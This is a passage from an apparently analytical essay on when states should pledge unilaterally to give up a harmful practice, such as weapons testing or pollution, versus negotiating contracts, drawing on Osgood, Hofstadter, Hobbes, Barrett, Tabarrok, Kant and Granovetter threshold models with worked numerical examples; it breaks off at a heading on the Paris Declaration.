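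An unconditional pledge can persuade others to follow only if they believe that the leader knows more than they do and that its experience applies to them. A weapon that is useless to a leader with better alternatives may still be valuable to a state that lacks them.

But setting an example may not depend entirely on private knowledge. *Leadership in Teams* reports an experiment on Hermalin's model in which leadership worked more through reciprocity than through signalling. If that is also true of states, a pledge might attract followers even when everyone already knows what the practice is worth.

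### Osgood's graduated initiatives

Kydd's model has one opening gesture, but the American psychologist Charles Osgood had earlier proposed a series of them in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He observed that in an arms race each side takes unilateral steps and the other responds with its own, and he suggested running this process in reverse. He called the programme Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT).

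A state following the programme first declares that it intends to reduce tension. It then announces a particular step and invites its rival to respond in some form. It carries out the step on schedule, in a way the rival can check, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It keeps taking such steps for a considerable time even if it gets no reply. No step may remove its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack or to resist a conventional one. The state may take more risk in later steps if the rival reciprocates, but it resists if the rival takes advantage.

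Each step a state announces under GRIT is a small unconditional pledge, because the state promises to carry it out whatever the rival does. The programme as a whole is conditional, since the size of later steps depends on the rival's behaviour and the state never promises to disarm completely no matter what happens.

Osgood's strategy differs from tit-for-tat mainly in its insistence on continuing without a reply. A rival may need time to notice a change of policy, or to believe in it. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival is responsive, and that a responsive rival answers any given step with probability 0.4, while an unresponsive one never answers. A single step then has only a 0.2 chance of getting a reply, but a series of five has a 0.46 chance of getting at least one. If all five fail, the chance that the rival is responsive falls from 0.5 to about 0.07, and a sixth step has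 only a 0.03 chance of success. It is therefore sensible to persist for a while, but after enough unanswered steps the rival is probably unresponsive.

The programme requires a practice that a state can give up in pieces. Each piece must be small enough to lose safely but large enough for the rival to notice. Dismantling a tenth of a large missile force could meet this requirement, but it is much harder to meet when a rival is already close to a decisive lead. Osgood's limits on risk also conflict with Kydd's result, since an aggressive state can most easily fake the smallest steps. A long series is more persuasive because the losses add up, but a peaceful state bears them too. Psychologists have since tested the programme in laboratories to see whether people reciprocate.

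### Acting without a holdout's consent

A pledge can take effect the day a government announces it, because no other country has to consent. The United States did not have to agree on a text with Russia or China before renouncing destructive anti-satellite tests. By contrast, a single holdout can keep a treaty like the 1996 ban on nuclear tests from taking effect.

In the earlier example of three testing states, each state's result is −3 while all of them test. If one of them will never join, a treaty that requires all three leaves everyone at −3 indefinitely. A state that pledges falls to −4 if nobody follows but rises to −2 if one rival does, so the pledge is worthwhile if the chance that one will follow is above one half. The two willing states could also sign a treaty without the third, but the harm would continue while they negotiated it.

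Pledging first makes sense only if partial restraint is worth having. If one remaining user can do all the damage, neither a pledge nor a treaty will work without that user. A state that pledges before talks begin also can no longer offer its restraint in exchange for anyone else's. The economist Michael Hoel showed that if a country cuts its pollution before negotiating, total pollution can end up higher. The case for pledging despite a holdout is therefore strongest when talks have failed or nobody expects them to start.

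### Parties that reason alike

In the arguments so far, the pledge influences what other states do. Douglas Hofstadter, an American computer scientist, argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that people can have reason to cooperate without any such influence. If two perfectly rational players face the same prisoner's dilemma, any argument that convinces one should convince the other, so they will make the same choice. With the payoffs used earlier, they will either both stop and get 4 each or both continue and get 2 each, so each should stop. Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

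The standard objection is that one player's choice does not cause the other's. The rival will either stop or continue, whatever this state privately decides. In a prisoner's dilemma, continuing leaves a state better off in both cases, however similar the players are.

A defender of Hofstadter can answer that one choice can be good evidence of another without causing it. Two copies of a computer program, given the same inputs, will produce the same output even if they have no contact. Someone writing the program would therefore have reason to make both copies cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to an agent who is simply choosing. Causal decision theorists count only what a choice causes, whereas evidential decision theorists also count what it is evidence of.

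Even on the evidential view, stopping is the better choice only if the players are very alike. Let r be the probability that the rival makes the same choice as this state. Stopping is then worth 4r and continuing is worth 6 − 4r, so stopping is better only if r is above 0.75. Hofstadter tried the idea on 20 people he knew. Each person made one choice, which applied in a pairing with every other player. A pair earned 3 dollars each if both cooperated and 1 dollar each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 5 dollars. The 14 who defected earned 43 dollars each and the six who cooperated earned 15, although all of them would have earned 57 if everyone had cooperated.

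The superrationality argument also suits simultaneous, private decisions better than public pledges. A rival that has heard the pledge is no longer in the same position as the state that made it, and if it believes the pledge, it can be sure of getting 6 by continuing. Governments also differ in their interests and in how they make decisions, so this is the weakest of the five arguments when applied to states.

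### What a state owes to outsiders

People harmed by a practice they take no part in have just as strong a claim against those responsible when the responsible party's rivals do the same thing. The rivals' conduct is often offered as a defense, and it has some force as a reply to the rivals, since a state that tests weapons can hardly complain that another state's tests endanger it. But the islanders of the South Pacific had no nuclear weapons. Fallout from French tests could reach them whether or not the Soviet Union was testing too, so nothing the Soviet Union did could weaken their claim against France.

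Even if we add the outsiders' benefit to d, a large enough gain in security would still outweigh this harm. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be harmed in this way would object that a state may not make itself safer by harming them, or may do so only to avoid a catastrophe. On this view, the state should stop even if there is no chance that others will follow.

The argument applies most clearly when stopping would spare someone harm. Each atmospheric test adds its own fallout, and each destructive test in orbit adds its own debris, so a state that stops reduces the harm. In other cases, a rival would take its place. If one country stops selling a weapon and another supplies the same buyer, the victims are no better off.

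### Playing one's part when others will not

Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, defends unilateral restraint even in cases of this second kind. The main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is George, a newly qualified chemist with a young family. The only job he can find is in chemical weapons research, which he abhors. If he refuses it, another equally capable chemist will do the same work, so his refusal won't slow the research. Woodard still thinks George can rationally refuse. The best thing the chemists could do as a group is stop this research altogether, and refusing the job is George's part in that. Woodard calls this a group-based reason, meaning one that comes from the value of what the group could do together.

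Woodard uses a game to show that such reasons exist. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 10 if both choose High, 6 if both choose Low and nothing if their choices differ. High is obviously right. But a player who asks only how best to respond to the other's choice will conclude that they should match it, which supports both choosing Low as well as both choosing High. High stands out only when the players compare the results of what they could do together. Woodard adds that individuals already reason like this about their own plans. Turning down one cigarette makes sense as part of giving up smoking, even if smoking it would do almost no harm.

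Philosophers who accept group-based reasons usually say that such reasons exist only when enough other members of the group are willing to cooperate. Woodard rejects this requirement. A person deciding whether to volunteer for six months should not rule it out merely because she predicts that her motivation will sometimes fail. Woodard thinks we should likewise consider what a group could do rather than what it will do. Unilateral arms reduction can therefore get part of its value from a possible general disarmament, even if that disarmament never happens.

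The two cases differ because the volunteer's future conduct depends partly on what she decides now, whereas other people's conduct may not depend on it at all. Woodard accepts this, but replies that predictions affect only how strong a reason is, not what a person or a group could do. A sceptic will probably object that no single government can choose general disarmament.

The more practical objection is that the view is reckless. A state that disarms because every state should, when its rivals have no intention of disarming, may invite disaster. Hobbes made a similar charge against anyone who carries out their side of a bargain first when nothing compels the other party to follow. Woodard agrees that playing one's part alone can be disastrous and that people often shouldn't do it. But this shows only that stronger reasons can outweigh a group-based reason, not that the reason doesn't exist.

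Woodard illustrates the reply with another of Williams's examples. Jim can save the rest of a group of captives from execution only by shooting one himself. His part in the best group action is not to shoot, since nobody should be shooting captives, but the consequences of refusing are so terrible that he should shoot. Like Jim, George faces unwilling partners, but less is at stake in his case, so the group-based reason is stronger and he should refuse the job.

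This answers the charge of recklessness, since a state that faced conquest if it disarmed alone could recognise a reason to disarm and still keep its weapons. But the view then gives little guidance on how much security a state should sacrifice. If a group-based reason is worth 2 in the original example, it lowers the threshold for p from 0.31 to 0.19. If it is worth 5, the state needs no followers. Woodard gives no way of choosing between such figures.

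The argument deserves less weight in arms control than in George's case, for two reasons. First, Woodard says that group-based reasons are clearest when playing one's part does no harm to others. George's refusal costs him and his family an income, but a government that disarms too early risks its citizens' lives. Second, Woodard worries that the view gives people reasons to join far too many hypothetical projects, and considers limiting it to cases where the others are either willing to cooperate or unreasonable in refusing. A state that keeps its weapons because it fears attack may be refusing reasonably, so under that limit a state with frightened rivals might have no group-based reason to disarm first. It would still have one if its rivals kept their weapons out of greed, but those rivals are also the most likely to exploit a pledge.

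## The case for a contract

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody has a duty to disarm first. In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines people who have no government and are free to do whatever they think will keep them alive. He argues that it is rational for them to seek peace by giving up some of this freedom, but only if others give up as much. Anyone who did so alone would "expose himself to prey".

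Hobbes argues that a promise is not enough when one party has to act before the other. Words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger unless people also fear some power that can punish them. The one who performs first therefore has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards, and "does but betray himself to his enemy". The next chapter, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, extends the point to good conduct in general. A person who keeps every promise where nobody else does brings about their own ruin.

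States have no government over them either, so this argument seems to count against contracts as well as pledges. But Hobbes also distinguishes contracts from free gifts. In a contract, each side gives something up in return for the other doing the same. People make free gifts, such as an unconditional pledge, in the hope of friendship or a good reputation.

The difference between a contract and a one-sided pledge matters even without a government to enforce agreements. Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answers that once one side has performed, the other should too, because nobody can survive alone and someone with a record of breaking agreements cannot count on finding allies. A rival that keeps testing weapons after another state pledges to stop has not broken any agreement, so it gains no such record. At most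 it is ungrateful. Hobbes condemns ingratitude because people who expect it stop making gifts, but that harms everyone rather than putting the ungrateful party in particular danger.

### What the rival compares

The main argument for a contract is that it changes what a rival gets by continuing the practice. Suppose the rival has the same payoffs as the state in the earlier example, with a direct benefit (d) of 1, a gain from others' restraint (G) of 10 and a temptation (A) of 3.

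| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| After this state's unconditional pledge | G + d (11) | G + A (13) |
| Under a contract | G + d (11) | 0 |

After an unconditional pledge, the rival benefits from this state's restraint whether or not the rival stops too, so it stops only if its temptation to continue is smaller than its direct benefit from stopping. Under a contract, this state resumes the practice if the rival does not stop. The rival then gets 11 if it stops and nothing if it doesn't, so even a strongly tempted rival may comply.

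In practice a rival can cheat until someone notices. Suppose the payoffs are totals for ten years, spread evenly. A rival that cheats gets 1.3 a year until the other side finds out and nothing afterwards, while one that complies gets 1.1 a year throughout. The cheat comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden for more than about eight and a half years. If the temptation were 30 instead of 3, less than three years would be enough. A contract therefore limits how long a rival can act on temptation, though the size of the temptation still matters. This doesn't help if a short period of cheating would give the rival a permanent advantage.

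A contract can also reduce the danger of performing first. Two states could dismantle their weapons in ten equal steps, with neither taking the next step until the other has completed the last. If the security lost (L) is 6 for the whole programme and proportionally less for each step, a state that cheats can reduce its partner's security by only about 0.6 before the partner stops. Under Osgood's programme, by contrast, a state continues without waiting for the other to respond.

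A contract's advantage is largest when the state knows little about its rival. In the earlier example of a rival whose direct benefit was uncertain, the rival had only a 0.4 chance of following a pledge, and the pledge was worth 1.4. Yet every possible rival would prefer a contract to carrying on as before, as long as this state's restraint is worth 10 to it. If bargaining lowers the state's payoff by 0.5 and everyone continues the practice when talks fail, the state should negotiate whenever the chance of success is above about 0.17.

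These arguments don't count against pledging to a rival whose direct benefit exceeds its temptation, such as a peaceful state in Kydd's model of reassurance. That rival only needs to believe the pledge, and a contract would add expense and delay.

### Giving away what could have been traded

With the same figures, this state's restraint makes its rival 10 better off and, once the rival has stopped too, leaves the state only 2 worse off, so it is a good thing to trade. A state that pledges restraint without conditions gives it away and has little left to offer.

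Suppose the two sides can pay each other and always divide equally whatever an agreement adds to their combined payoffs. If neither has stopped, both start from 0, and an agreement to stop together gives them 22 in total, or 11 each. If this state has already pledged to stop, it starts from −5 and its rival from 13. An agreement that the rival will stop too then adds 14, or 7 each, so the state ends up with 2 and its rival with 20. The state has to pay its rival 9 to stop, though the rival would have stopped without payment if the two had agreed to stop together from the start.

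In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) studied this difficulty for countries that share the damage from pollution. As Sturm and Weimann (2004) explain in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, all countries in the model choose their cuts at the same time, and all but one consider only their own costs and benefits. The remaining country cuts more than its own costs and benefits would justify, perhaps because its people value clean air for its own sake. Each additional unit of cuts benefits every country less than the last, and costs more for the country that makes it. So when one country cuts more, the others benefit less from each unit they cut, and they make smaller cuts.

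Sturm and Weimann give figures for five countries. For four of them, the benefit of cutting one more unit of pollution is 500 minus the total that all five have cut, and the cost is six times what the country itself has cut. If the fifth country has no special concern for the environment, it cuts 30 units and the others cut 47 each, for a total of 218. At that point the benefit and the cost of another unit are both 282 for each of the four. If the fifth country does have a special concern, it cuts 40 units, the others fall back to 46 each, and the total is 224, so its ten extra units reduce pollution by only six.

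The result is worse if negotiations follow. Sturm and Weimann report Hoel's finding that the early cut weakens the leading country's bargaining position, so total cuts after the talks are smaller than they would have been without the early cut. A much cruder example shows how this could happen. Two countries can each cut ten units, and in the talks each will cut a unit only if the other cuts a new one in return. If both wait for the talks, they cut 20 units between them. If one cuts four beforehand, it has only six left to trade, the other cuts six in return, and the total is 16.

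Hoel concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to press its government into cutting alone. But this conclusion depends on other countries cutting less when the first country cuts more. Hoel also expressly set aside whether one country's action might lead others to act similarly. In the cruder example, the loss comes entirely from the rule that only new cuts count. If the two countries measured their cuts from a date before the first one acted, they would still reach 20.

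Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, drops the assumption that everyone knows the cost of cuts. If costs are uncertain but similar across countries, a country that discovers its costs are low can reveal this by cutting more, and the others may then cut more too. This is close to Hermalin's account of leadership.

Brandt warns that the country that goes first has probably overestimated the response it will get, because it is the one with the highest hopes. Suppose three governments will pledge only if they think the chance of being followed (p) is above 0.31. The true value is 0.25, and they estimate it at 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. Their average is right, but only the government that is too optimistic will pledge. If only one government wants to go first, it should ask why the others are less hopeful, and probably lower its estimate.

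### How many parties a contract can hold

With more than two parties, a contract has to attract members as well as restrain them. Suppose ten parties share a harmful practice. A party that stops gives up 7 units of benefit, and every party, including the one that stops, gains 2. Each party therefore takes a net loss of 5 by stopping, whatever the others do, although all would gain if everyone stopped.

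| Parties that have stopped | Result for each that has stopped | Result for each that continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| Three | −1 | 6 |
| Four | 1 | 8 |
| Five | 3 | 10 |
| Nine | 11 | 18 |
| Ten | 13 | – |

The smallest group that can gain by itself has four members here, a number Schelling calls k. Each member gains 1, while each of the six outsiders gains 8 for doing nothing. Schelling observes that members of such a group may resent the free riders and still be better off than with no agreement.

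A group of four also has to hold together, and Barrett (1994) examined this kind of problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In Barrett's model, nobody can enforce a treaty, and an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

The group of four passes this test. If one member resumed the practice, the other three would get −1 each by keeping to the agreement, so they would resume too. The defector would then get 0 instead of 1, so it has a reason to stay. A fifth party has no reason to join, because it would get 3 inside the agreement and already gets 8 outside.

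A larger group fails because its members cannot credibly threaten to break it up. If all ten have stopped and one leaves, the other nine still get 11 each. They could punish the defector by resuming, but each would give up that 11. The defector can therefore expect them to keep to the agreement, and its own payoff rises from 13 to 18. The same reasoning applies to every group larger than four, so the stable agreement produces a combined gain of 52, compared with 130 if everyone stopped.

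Parties can often choose how much to restrain themselves, as well as whether to. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, has published an example of Barrett's in which ten identical countries decide how far to reduce pollution. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the cut that is best for itself. The treaty attracts three members, which cut 120 units each, while outsiders cut 40 each. Each member gets a payoff of 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth member would get only 5,600, so no other country joins. The treaty raises the combined payoff of all ten from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the possible improvement.

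Barrett found that when many countries share a problem, a treaty attracts most of them only if full cooperation would be hardly better than no cooperation. When a treaty has many members, one country's departure does little harm to each of the others, so they have little reason to respond strongly. The remaining members do make smaller cuts, but the difference is too small to deter a country from leaving if its own cuts are costly. A second model, in which countries meet repeatedly and can renegotiate after a breach, gave similarly discouraging results.

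The stable group also has to form. There are 210 ways to choose four parties out of ten, and each party would prefer a choice that leaves it out, so they might all wait for others to volunteer. Differences between the parties make it easier to form a group, because those with the most to gain are the obvious founders, and a contract among a few strong parties may later attract others.

In some conflicts, no partial agreement can work, however many members it has. Schelling contrasts whaling with building a lighthouse. Shipowners can profit from a lighthouse once enough of them share its cost, and others who use the light for free do them no harm. Whalers who agree to limit their catch may gain nothing if enough others hunt without limit. A contract to give up a weapon resembles the whalers' agreement if the weapons of those who don't sign can do all the damage by themselves.

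### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional pledge is a middle course because it requires no treaty and does not commit a party to stopping alone. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates the possible outcomes with a river that will flood a plain unless the townspeople build a dike. Each person gets 900 if everyone helps and 950 if the others build the dike without them, but loses 100 by working alone.

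Each person has two reasons to stay at home. The work may be wasted (the security lost, L), and if it isn't, the dike will also protect those who did nothing (the temptation, A). Suppose the mayor announces that work will begin only if enough people volunteer. Nobody can lose 100, but a selfish person would still rather free ride and get 950 than work and get 900. If the mayor instead announces that work will begin only if everybody volunteers, free riding becomes impossible too, because each person gets 900 if all agree and nothing otherwise.

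States could make threshold pledges on the same principle, each promising to stop if a stated number of states make the same promise. In the ten-party example, a threshold of four would protect a state from stopping in a group too small to benefit. But a state could still refuse to sign and hope that four others would. With a threshold of ten, every party would have to choose between 13 and 0.

But the parties may not stick to a threshold of ten. If nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine can lower the threshold and get 11 each instead of nothing. A party that foresees this will refuse to sign, and will get 18. The threshold has to be hard to change, or the parties will return to Barrett's small stable group.

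Conditional pledges can also fail because everyone waits for everyone else. Tabarrok points out that if volunteering takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, people who expect the others to stay at home will stay at home too, and the expectation comes true. A government might quarrel with its own military over a conditional pledge and gain nothing if too few others sign.

If two states each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word forever without either stopping. If each instead promises to stop on 1 January provided the other has made the same promise by then, both conditions are met as soon as both have promised. A contract should therefore make each state's commitment depend on the others' promises rather than their actions, set a common date, and appoint someone to count the signatures.

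Tabarrok's own solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays everyone who signed if too few people sign. His essay *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) uses the example of a public good that costs 800 dollars and is worth 100 dollars to each of ten people. Each person agrees to pay 80 dollars if all ten agree, and the organiser promises each signer 5 dollars if the scheme fails. Someone who expects the others to sign gains 20 dollars by signing and nothing by refusing. Someone who expects them to refuse gains 5 dollars by signing. Signing is the better choice either way, so the fear that others will refuse no longer leads people to refuse. If everyone reasons this way, all ten sign and the organiser pays no bonus.

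Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, says that the method has worked in laboratory experiments. It is less reliable when the organiser does not know what the good is worth to each person. In one of Tabarrok's examples from 1998, each person's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and one. With a large group, the contract that brings the organiser the most profit succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that these contracts usually cannot raise much money, because it is hard to find many people who certainly value a good above some minimum.

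For states, a bonus would help most where all of them want the agreement but each doubts the others. Even a small bonus might then be enough, since a state loses little by making a conditional pledge if the condition is never met. But a state that prefers a world where everyone is armed would refuse a small bonus, and with a threshold of ten, its refusal would make the scheme fail.

### Delay and holdouts

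The harm continues while the parties bargain. Suppose again that the figures are totals for ten years, and that talks take three years. A contract is then worth 7.7 instead of 11. In the earlier comparison, an unconditional pledge was worth 3 and bargaining subtracted 0.5, so the contract needed a 0.32 chance of success to match the pledge. With the delay, it needs a chance of about 0.45.

Supporters of negotiation can reply that the parties can halt the practice during the talks, provided they all do. A temporary halt is easier to agree on than a treaty because everyone can resume if the talks fail. But a party that is content with the halt has little reason to sign anything stricter, and may prefer talks that never end.

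The members of a contract could pay a holdout to join. In the ten-party example, a fifth party loses 5 by joining a group of four, while the four gain 8 between them, so they could cover its loss. But each of the four would prefer that the other three pay.

According to Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, payments under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, made it attractive for poor countries to take part but shifted the difficulty to getting rich countries to pay. Barrett concludes that compensation by itself has almost no effect on how much cooperation a self-enforcing treaty can sustain.

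Members can also penalize parties that stay outside. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members. Suppose that in the ten-party example each member's trade restrictions reduce every outsider's payoff by 1. With four members, an outsider gets 4 and would get only 3 by joining, so it stays out. With six members, it gets 6 and would get 7 by joining, so it joins, and so do the other outsiders. As Barrett notes, joining the treaty then resembles an assurance game, even though supplying the restraint is still a prisoner's dilemma.

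The restrictions have to be believable, since they usually hurt those who impose them too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that strong trade measures would be credible or legitimate in a climate treaty. Barrett proposes instead dividing the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Similarly, states that cannot agree to give up a whole class of weapons might make progress on one type if they can stop each other from expanding the others.

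### Verification without trust

Detecting breaches of a contract may require inspectors whom neither side wants near its weapons. Schelling notes that enforcement usually depends on whether people can monitor each party's choice or only the total. For example, instruments might detect a pollutant in the air but not its source. Members would then know that somebody had cheated, but suspending the contract would punish them all.

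Pledges also face this problem to some extent, because rivals have less reason to follow a state if they cannot check whether it has stopped. But a pledging state mainly needs to make its own conduct visible, while a state with a contract must also be able to check the conduct of the others.

Some agreements also hold with little inspection, because cheating would not be worthwhile even if it succeeded. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, study two countries that could both disarm. Each divides its resources between weapons and useful goods, and the winner of a war seizes part of what the other has produced. If one country disarms because it expects peace, the other can win with a very small force.

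Suppose each country can produce 100 units, half of which an enemy could seize. A country that attacked a disarmed neighbour would seize 50 units and keep its own 100. If war destroys nothing, the attacker ends up with 150 units, and the agreement fails. If war destroys more than a third of all output, the attacker ends up with less than 100, so the country does better by keeping the peace.

Inequality makes such an agreement harder to sustain. If one country can produce 60 units and the other 140, the poorer one could win 70 by attacking, for a total of 130 before destruction. The poorer country would be deterred only if war destroyed more than 54 per cent of output. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that a gift from the richer country to the poorer one can sometimes preserve peace, even without a promise in return. If the richer country gave 20 units, that threshold would fall to 43 per cent.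 These results assume that both sides know all the payoffs. A government that underestimated the damage from war might still attack.

States seem to keep most of the treaties they sign. Barrett calls the record of compliance exemplary and suggests that a reputation for cheating makes it harder to enter later agreements, which is close to Hobbes's answer to the Fool. But a good record is weak evidence that contracts can restrain a strongly tempted state, because governments may avoid treaties that require them to give up something they badly want.

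### Weapons built to be traded away

The prospect of a contract can also lead parties to expand the practice before they agree to limit it. If unilateral restraint weakens a state's position in later talks, expansion may strengthen that position. A government may therefore build a weapon as a bargaining chip, intending to give it up in exchange for a concession.

Suppose each of two states can spend 1 on an extra programme that would leave its rival 4 worse off if talks failed. As before, an agreement to stop gives them 22 in total, and they divide the gain from agreement equally. Without any extra programmes, each gets 11. If only one state builds, its rival would lose more if talks failed, so it accepts worse terms. The builder gets 13, or 12 after paying for the programme, and the rival gets 9. If both build, neither gains a bargaining advantage, and each gets 11, less the 1 it spent.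 Building is better for each state whatever the other does, so negotiating an end to the first prisoner's dilemma creates a second, in which both states build and finish with 10 instead of 11.

Both sides are even worse off if the talks fail, since each has spent 1 and suffers a further 4 from its rival's programme. A defender of bargaining chips can reply that a rival that did not fear the talks failing might never have agreed to negotiate. That is plausible when one side is far ahead, but it does not apply when both sides build and neither gains leverage.

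A freeze at the start of the talks would limit the damage. So would a rule that measures concessions against the level of weapons each side had at some earlier date, so that a state earns no credit for scrapping what it has just built. Such a rule would make new weapons less useful as bargaining chips, but they would still have some use because they would threaten the rival if the talks failed.

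## The case for a contract among the strong, followed by pledges

The few strongest parties that use a harmful practice could sign a contract to give it up, and the rest could then make their own pledges to stop. On this view, the strong need a contract because each threatens the others and would be tempted to continue after the others stopped. The weak mostly fear the strong, so they may give up the practice without bargaining once that danger is gone.

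This seems to conflict with Barrett's finding that a treaty stalls at a few members because outsiders do better by staying out, but the outsiders in the two cases have different motives. A country that pollutes saves money by polluting, however many others stop, while a country that keeps a weapon only for protection has less use for it each time another country disarms.

### Kant's federation

*Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), by the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, describes how peace could spread outwards from a centre. Like Hobbes, Kant thought states with no common authority endanger each other just by existing side by side. Standing armies make this worse, because each state tries to have more soldiers than the others, and the expense can make a short war seem cheaper than a long peace. Kant wanted states to abolish these armies eventually, but he counted this among the duties a state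 may postpone as long as it keeps the aim in view, so a state with armed neighbours did not have to disarm at once.

Kant's solution was a federation of free states. If a powerful and enlightened people formed a republic, it would tend towards peace, because the citizens who decided whether to go to war would also have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. Other states could join this republic in a league to protect each other's freedom, and the league could gradually grow to include all states. It would have no power to coerce its members. Kant thought a world republic would be better in theory, but states would not accept one. He warned that a mere alliance against war would always be in danger of breaking down.

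The combined view keeps Kant's idea of a powerful centre, but replaces his one peaceful republic with a few rivals bound by a contract. It also lets other states follow without joining anything. Kant expected self-interest, particularly in trade, to push states towards peace, but he did not work out when a state outside the league would do better by following its members than by exploiting them.

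### When two of three rivals can stop

In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare (2021) uses game theory to study how three rival states could all stop arming. Each state that stops produces 2 units of benefit, such as lower tension, which all three share equally, but it loses 1 unit itself. A state that stops alone therefore gets 2/3 − 1 = −1/3.

| States that have stopped | Result for each that has stopped | Result for each that continues |
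|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Two | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Three | 1 | – |

Two states that stop together are better off than if everyone had continued, although the outsider gains more. Let n be the number of states and r the total benefit from one state's restraint divided by what that state gives up. A coalition of m states gains by stopping if m is greater than n/r. Here n is 3 and r is 2, so n/r is 1.5 and two states are enough. If r were below 1.5, no pair could gain. In the earlier ten-party example, r is 20/7 and n/r is 3.5, so the minimum is four members.

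Zagare then uses a result by the political scientist Norman Schofield to show how the pair could recruit the third state. If all three stop, their combined payoff rises from 2 to 3. The pair can then offer the third state 5/3, more than the 4/3 it gets by continuing, and still keep 2/3 each instead of 1/3. A coalition that is rational for only two of the states therefore makes it possible for all three to pause.

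However, the pair has to form first, and either member could get 2/3 instead of 1/3 by breaking its word. Zagare suggests that a sudden shared threat might drive two states together, or that one state might be so large that it would gain from restraint even if it acted alone. Even then, the outsider stops only because the founders pay it. In this model, each state loses more than it gains by stopping, however many others have already stopped. Zagare calls the conditions for ending such a race "quite restrictive". Outsiders will stop without payment only if their reasons for continuing weaken as others stop.

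### A chain of pledges

Suppose a harmful practice gives two strong parties 30 units of power each and eight weak parties 5 units each. If one strong party stopped alone, the other could keep its 30 units and dominate it, so the two need a contract. Both would be better off if they stopped together, even with 40 units still spread across eight separate weak parties.

The weak parties want the practice only for protection. Each has a tolerance, the largest number of units that others can still be using when it is willing to stop. Their tolerances are 35, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0. Each weak party faces 95 units at the start and would still face 65 if one strong party stopped, so no weak party would stop in either case. Once both strong parties have stopped, each weak party faces only the 35 units of the other seven.

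| Weak parties that have stopped | Units that each remaining one faces | Highest remaining tolerance | The same, if the 30 is changed to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| One | 30 | 30 | 25 (chain halts) |
| Two | 25 | 25 | – |
| Three | 20 | 20 | – |
| Four | 15 | 15 | – |
| Five | 10 | 10 | – |
| Six | 5 | 5 | – |
| Seven | 0 | 0 | – |

With the original tolerances, all eight stop in turn. If one party's tolerance is 25 instead of 30, the chain ends after one pledge. Each of the seven remaining parties then faces 30 units, and none of them will accept more than 25.

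The strong parties can repair the chain by adding the party whose tolerance changed to the core group. When all three stop by contract, the seven parties outside face 30 units each. The one with a tolerance of 35 stops, which leaves the others facing 25, and the chain continues until every party has stopped. A slightly larger contract can therefore lead six more parties to stop without signing it.

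The sociologist Mark Granovetter developed the theory behind such chains, adapting Schelling's work on why people leave a neighbourhood. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before that person joins. If s is the share rioting now, the share rioting in the next period is F(s), the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than s. The riot stops growing when F(s) equals s.

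Suppose 100 people have different thresholds for joining a riot: one needs 0 others to be rioting first, the next needs 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends with one broken window, although the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer people's motives from what a group ends up doing. In the example of the weak parties, the average tolerance falls only from 17.5 to 16.9, but the number of followers falls from eight to one. An agreement can therefore fail to spread even when the outsiders are not especially attached to the practice.

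Real chains may be less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make a group's behaviour less sensitive to such gaps. In the stalled chain, any of the seven remaining parties might stop for its own reasons, such as a change of government. The other six would then face 25 units each, and the chain would restart.

### Why this contract grows

In the ten-party example, a party loses 5 by stopping, whether three or nine others have stopped, so the treaty's members would have to pay every recruit. In the chain, each party that stops reduces the security the next one would lose by stopping (L). The weak parties also have no temptation (A) to continue once the danger is gone.

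Suppose protection is worth 1 to a weak party for each unit that others still hold. A party with a tolerance of 25 then gets a direct benefit (d) of 25 from stopping, and it stops once L is 25 or less. If the chain stalls, a single small payment can restart it. After the first weak party has stopped, a party with a tolerance of 25 faces 30 units, so it will stop for a payment of 5. The rest then stop without payment, which removes the danger that the payment compensated for.

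But a small temptation can prevent the chain from starting. If each weak party could gain another 5 by using the practice to bully a neighbour, every tolerance would fall by 5. The highest would then be 30, but the parties would still face 35 units after the strong had stopped, so none of the weak parties would stop too.

A core group can sometimes outweigh such a temptation. In this example, a trade penalty of 5 on every party that continued would cancel it. A practice can also lose its respectability, and a government that keeps it then loses standing abroad or with its own citizens. Shared technology helps if it gives outsiders a substitute, because they then give up less by stopping. If the weak want only protection, removing the main threat may be enough by itself.

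### The Paris Declaration

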